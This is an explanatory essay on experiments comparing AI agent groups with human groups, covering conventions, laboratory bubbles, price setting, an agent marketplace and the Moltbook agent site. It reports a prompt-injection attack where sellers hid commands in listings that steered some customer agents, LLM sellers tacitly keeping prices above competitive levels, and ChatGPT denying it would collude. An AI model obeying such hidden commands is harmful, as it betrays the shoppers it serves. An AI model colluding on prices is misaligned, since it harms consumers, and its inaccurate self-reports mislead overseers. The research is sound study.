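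If METR is right, predictions of how much AI would speed up research were too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and thezvi reports that METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration. In August 2026, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4 percent chance to a pace as fast as the one METR found three months later. The group calculates that this pace is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Many readers had thought that scenario far too fast.

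These forecasters knew the subject well and were forecasting only months ahead, so their errors are a reason to put wide margins on longer forecasts. But METR's estimate is too uncertain to score their forecasts strictly. Greenblatt would be right if the true speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of what METR thought plausible.

The AI Futures Project has since brought its forecasts forward. On 10 November, all six of its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that can do all of an AI company's coding and choose research directions as well as its best people. They called their analysis highly preliminary and assumed that nobody deliberately slows development. The analysis leads to a prediction that others can check within about a year. If AI has raised the pace of progress once and that pace now holds, 2027 should bring about two years of progress at the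 old rate, or some 30 points on Anthropic's index. If each improvement speeds up the next, their model gives four to five years of progress, or 60 to 75 points.

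## Whether groups of AI agents behave like groups of people

Faster AI research would make it cheaper to run large numbers of AI agents, meaning AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. More of them would then buy, sell and bargain with one another. Social scientists have long studied trading and bargaining, but only among people. The law of supply and demand might describe any agents that trade, or it might depend on habits particular to humans.

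Researchers can test whether groups of AI agents behave like groups of people by having people play a simple game in a laboratory and then having AI agents play it by the same rules. The historical record doesn't allow this comparison, but such games are much smaller and simpler than a real economy.

### The wage of a worker anyone can copy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applied standard social science to a world run by brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to respond as that person would. Hanson wrote in Angle Journal (2015) that an em "thinks and feels like a human", and that he could therefore study its world with ordinary theories from economics and other fields.

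His clearest prediction is that competition will drive an em's wage down towards the cost of running it. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20. Anyone who makes another copy gains $19 an hour, so people keep making copies and have to accept lower pay to find work for them all. If employers spend the same total on this work whatever the wage, and hire 1,000 copies at $20, they will hire 2,000 at $10 and 20,000 at $1. Copying then stops, because one more em would earn no more than it costs to run.

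Hanson gave a fuller version to the technology site Gizmodo:

wage = running cost + training cost per copy + whatever it takes to get a second able em to compete

If training the original cost $2 million and 20,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, training adds only 5 cents to the cost of each hour of work. The last term matters because the owner of the only em with a rare skill could limit the number of copies and keep the wage high.

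This argument assumes that owners copy ems when doing so is profitable and that employers hire the cheapest able worker. It barely depends on how ems think. It is a version of Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until wages fall to subsistence. According to Econlib, that theory was a colossal failure for biological humans but would work for minds that anyone can copy like software.

Laws could prevent this. Hanson agreed that a minimum wage could keep pay up, but he warned in his blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that it could also give criminals a reason to secretly copy ems and force the copies to work. If an em costs $10 a year and earns $100, a criminal can gain $90 a year from each copy.

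Hanson's predictions about how ems would live are less secure, because they depend on ems resembling ordinary people. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, probably humble workaholics with little private life. If one person in a million would happily work every waking hour, such people would have no visible effect on average working hours today, but their copies could make up most of the em workforce. In another Econlib post, Caplan concluded that ems would in practice differ only modestly from other kinds of AI. His objection is strong, but it leaves the wage prediction intact, because workaholics would compete at least as hard as ordinary people.

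### Economic theory and a science of machines

Some economic rules hold for almost any buyer, as the economist Gary Becker argued in 1962. If shoppers each have $12 and divide it at random between apples and pears, they buy an average of six apples when apples cost $1 and three when apples cost $2. A limited budget is enough to make demand fall as the price rises, even if nobody reasons about what to buy.

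In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2015), David Parkes and Michael Wellman expected economic theory to fit AI better than it fits humans. Economists usually assume that people choose the best action given their beliefs and goals. Real people often fail to do this, but AI researchers try to build agents that succeed. Four years later, in *Machine Behaviour*, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues called for a separate science that would observe AI systems much as biologists observe animals, including in groups and alongside people. Economists could deduce much of what AI agents will do if designers achieve what Parkes and Wellman described, but otherwise researchers will have to observe the agents to find out.

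Groups of AI agents may behave differently from groups of people because many of the agents can be copies of each other. Suppose 1,000 traders each have a 10 percent chance of selling in a panic. If they decide independently, the number who sell will almost always be between 70 and 130. If they are copies that always decide alike, there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 sell. The average is 100 sellers in both cases, but the copies can all sell at once and crash the market in an afternoon. Real copies are less uniform than this, because they receive different information and their answers contain some randomness.

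Speed can also change an outcome even if motives stay the same. Suppose a shop gains $1,000 a day by undercutting its rival. If the rival takes a week to respond, the shop gains $7,000, but if the rival's software responds within a second, the shop gains about one cent and has almost no reason to cut its price. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on this problem back to 1999 and cites evidence that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace.

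Most current AI agents also run on language models, which learned from text people wrote. Such a model may sell in a falling market because people in its training text did, although it has no savings to lose. It may therefore reproduce a human pattern without the human cause, and the pattern could disappear in a situation nobody has written about. Its training text may even describe the experiment it is taking part in.

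### Settling on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether AI agents can develop a convention with nobody in charge. Each group consisted of 24 copies of one language model. In each round, two agents paired at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention a group.

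All four models still settled on a single shared letter, as groups of people had in earlier experiments, and three of them did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed. The agents mostly followed a simple rule. In a version with only two letters, one model kept its letter after 99.4 percent of matches and switched after 97.3 percent of failures. A mathematical model that used much the same rule, with no other psychology, reproduced the course of the experiment. That makes it less surprising that the result carried over from people to AI agents.

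Copies of Llama-3.1, a model from Meta, began by picking the letters Q and M about equally often. But after two mismatches, an agent whose partner had just picked M chose M 85 percent of the time, while an agent whose partner had just picked Q chose Q only 45 percent of the time. This difference built up as the agents interacted, until whole groups favoured M. A developer who tested one agent at a time, with no history of earlier rounds, would have found no bias.

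Ashery and his co-authors then added agents that always picked the other letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent can overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. The lowest figure corresponds to one such agent in a group of 48. That group was twice the usual size and its agents had shorter memories, so the set-up may account for part of the range. Even so, applying the human figure of 25 percent to these groups could give an estimate that is far too high or far too low.

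### Bubbles in experimental markets

Human traders in laboratory markets often push prices far above what an asset is worth. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran one of these experiments with AI agents. A share paid either 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal probability, while cash earned 5 percent interest. The average payment was 0.7, so the share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 at the end. Each market had 20 copies of one model and lasted 30 periods. The researchers also ran 19 markets with people for comparison.

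The average price in the human markets typically differed from the share's true value by about 21, more than the share was worth. The typical difference was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models. The agents' strategies also varied less than people's did. But Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, while Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the share well below its value, further below than any human market did.

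These results seem to favour Parkes and Wellman, but a later experiment complicates them. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 5 percent is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the asset's true value, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an exaggerated forecast nearly comes true. Agents earned more for accurate forecasts and could not forecast above 1,000. They knew the dividend and the interest rate, but not this equation.

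Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, meaning the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Three stayed at or very close to 60. The other seven formed no bubble, but their forecasts were biased in ways economic theory rules out.

| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
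| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 66 | | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | | |

In markets where Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, does the trading, bubbles form roughly as often as they do among people, and prices rise roughly as high. But Qwen's bubbles grow quickly and deflate slowly, the reverse of people's, so the similar frequency and peak prices may have different causes.

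Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model is clever enough to extrapolate a rising trend but not to work out the true value. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared. The explanation fits most of the results, but o3, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI, formed a bubble in all six of its markets. Whether bubbles formed also depended on whether the instructions encouraged agents to extrapolate more steeply.

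Mixing the models made markets much harder to predict. Nearly every model on its own produced the same kind of outcome in every run. When six different models shared a market, 26 of 50 runs had a bubble, although only two of the six formed bubbles on their own. Henning and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, where one of their three mixed markets had a bubble. So a regulator can't learn how a market containing all of the models will behave by testing each one separately.

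Rational agents do not necessarily stabilize such a market. Placed among five Qwen agents, Google's Gemini-3-Flash soon stopped forecasting the true value of 60, began to predict what the others would forecast, and followed the trend. This was sensible, because the true value is a poor forecast when everyone else expects 200. Gemini earned 536 points a period, while the Qwen agents in its markets earned 388, but it also made the market more volatile. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously and dampened the swings, but earned only 320. A perfect forecaster would have earned 1,300. Parkes and Wellman's expectation holds best when every agent in the market is rational.

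### Sellers that avoid a price war

Economists have long known that two sellers may keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the other to match a price cut with one of its own. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent received past prices and its own sales and profits. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not communicate, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

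Each product cost 1 to make. Under the experiment's demand equation, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. When the instructions reminded agents that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Prices were higher when the instructions only repeated that agents should not undermine profits. They sometimes exceeded the monopoly level, and the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would.

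To find out why, they rewound the experiment to an earlier moment and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, whereas it fell by 0.038 when they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor. They also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effect is small compared with the gap between 1.47 and 1.92, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of that gap.

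The pattern has lasted longer than most findings about language models. Fish and colleagues collected their first data in December 2023, and found in February 2026 that GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, also priced above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* describes similar behavior in another experiment, where firms run by language models that could remember earlier rounds divided up markets without communicating. Fish and her co-authors also cite a related finding that human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut competitors.

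A shop owner could not detect any of this by asking ChatGPT. When the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

### Shoppers that take the first offer

Competition normally rewards sellers who offer a better product or a lower price. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to see whether this holds when AI agents do both the buying and selling. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and the agent had to find the restaurant that offered both at the lowest price. Customer agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

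When the search tool gave each customer agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With a realistic search tool, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4 percent for GPT-4o, by 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. People can also choose badly when they have too many options, but the cause may be different here. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and some were apparently worse at guessing which ones to contact.

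The agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. They rarely accepted the third. This does no harm if all offers are equally good, but it gives businesses less reason to improve their offers and more reason to reply faster. A restaurant that cut its prices by a fifth but replied a second later than its competitor would lose most of these customers.

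Some businesses tried to cheat, and their success again varied widely. Fake awards and invented reviews, which also work on people, attracted customer agents running on weaker models. A business could also hide a command in its description telling customer agents to choose it. Businesses that did this often received every payment from agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. Human shoppers have no equivalent weakness, so studying human markets would not have led anyone to test for it.

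Bansal and colleagues note that their agents did not learn from earlier purchases. In a lasting market, customers who kept overpaying would have a reason to replace their agents, and the preference for first offers might fade. However, that correction would come from people, and only if they noticed they were overpaying.

### Moltbook

Laboratory groups are small, so Moltbook attracted a lot of interest when it launched in late January 2026. It is a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites the homepage's claim of more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Many of the agents also worked as personal assistants or programmers.

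Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 AI agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others, much as people do. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reviews studies in which a few participants and posts accounted for most of the activity and attention, which is also common among people. But in one of these studies, the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of upvotes, a far larger share than in comparable human systems.

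It is unclear how much of this the agents did by themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the interaction, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that agents "may operate autonomously". Agents did not have to be linked to a known human operator. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that describes Moltbook in its title as a network that "any human can control". Wiz found an exposed database containing millions of the keys that software uses to log in, and anyone with an agent's key could potentially have posted in its name.

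Even if no person had interfered, the results would be hard to interpret. Language models have learned from huge amounts of online discussion, so an agent on a site that looks like Reddit may simply write what people write on Reddit. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the activity is social at all or "largely an as-if performance". Hiding the scores in a random half of the site's communities could help to distinguish imitation from a response to rewards. If agents there behaved as before, they would be imitating people who respond to rewards. If their behaviour changed, the scores themselves would matter, whatever the agents had read.

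### Which regularities carried over

| Regularity among people | Among AI agents | Effect of the model or the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Groups settle on a shared convention | Yes, with all four models | One model took longer |
| A minority of about 25% can overturn a convention | No, the share ranged from 2% to 67% | Depended on the model and the letter |
| Speculation causes bubbles | Only with some models | Switching off reasoning ended one model's bubbles |
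| Two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement | Yes | A few words changed how high |
| Better and cheaper offers win customers | Partly | Every model favoured early offers, some almost always |
| A few posts get most of the attention | Yes, but more unequally | Unclear, because operators chose both |

The direction of an effect carried over from people to AI agents more often than its size. One would expect this if the rules of a game produce the direction and the players determine the size. Whoever is playing, matching letters earns players a higher reward than not matching, and a seller who expects retaliation has a reason to keep prices up. Hanson's wage prediction also concerns a direction that the rules would produce, although nobody has yet tested it with AI agents that compete for pay. The share of stubborn agents needed to change a convention, however, depends on how the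 players react to surprises, so the share measured in people is a poor guide to the share for AI agents.

Measurements of AI agents go out of date faster than measurements of people, because developers replace the models every few months. Economists could use several decades of data to estimate how people save, because people changed slowly. A company can switch all its agents to a new model overnight, and every relationship estimated on the old model may change at once. This is an extreme form of the Lucas critique, because the way agents form expectations may change along with the expectations themselves.

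These experiments also cannot test some parts of social science. The agents pursued assigned points or profits, and they had no rent to pay, children to raise or old age to save for. Their behaviour in a market is therefore little evidence of what they would consume, or whether they would want to vote. None of the markets mixed AI agents with people, although real markets will contain both for a long time. Researchers could learn which results last by running the human and AI versions of an experiment together and repeating it with each new generation of models. So far the best candidate is pricing above the competitive level, which has persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.
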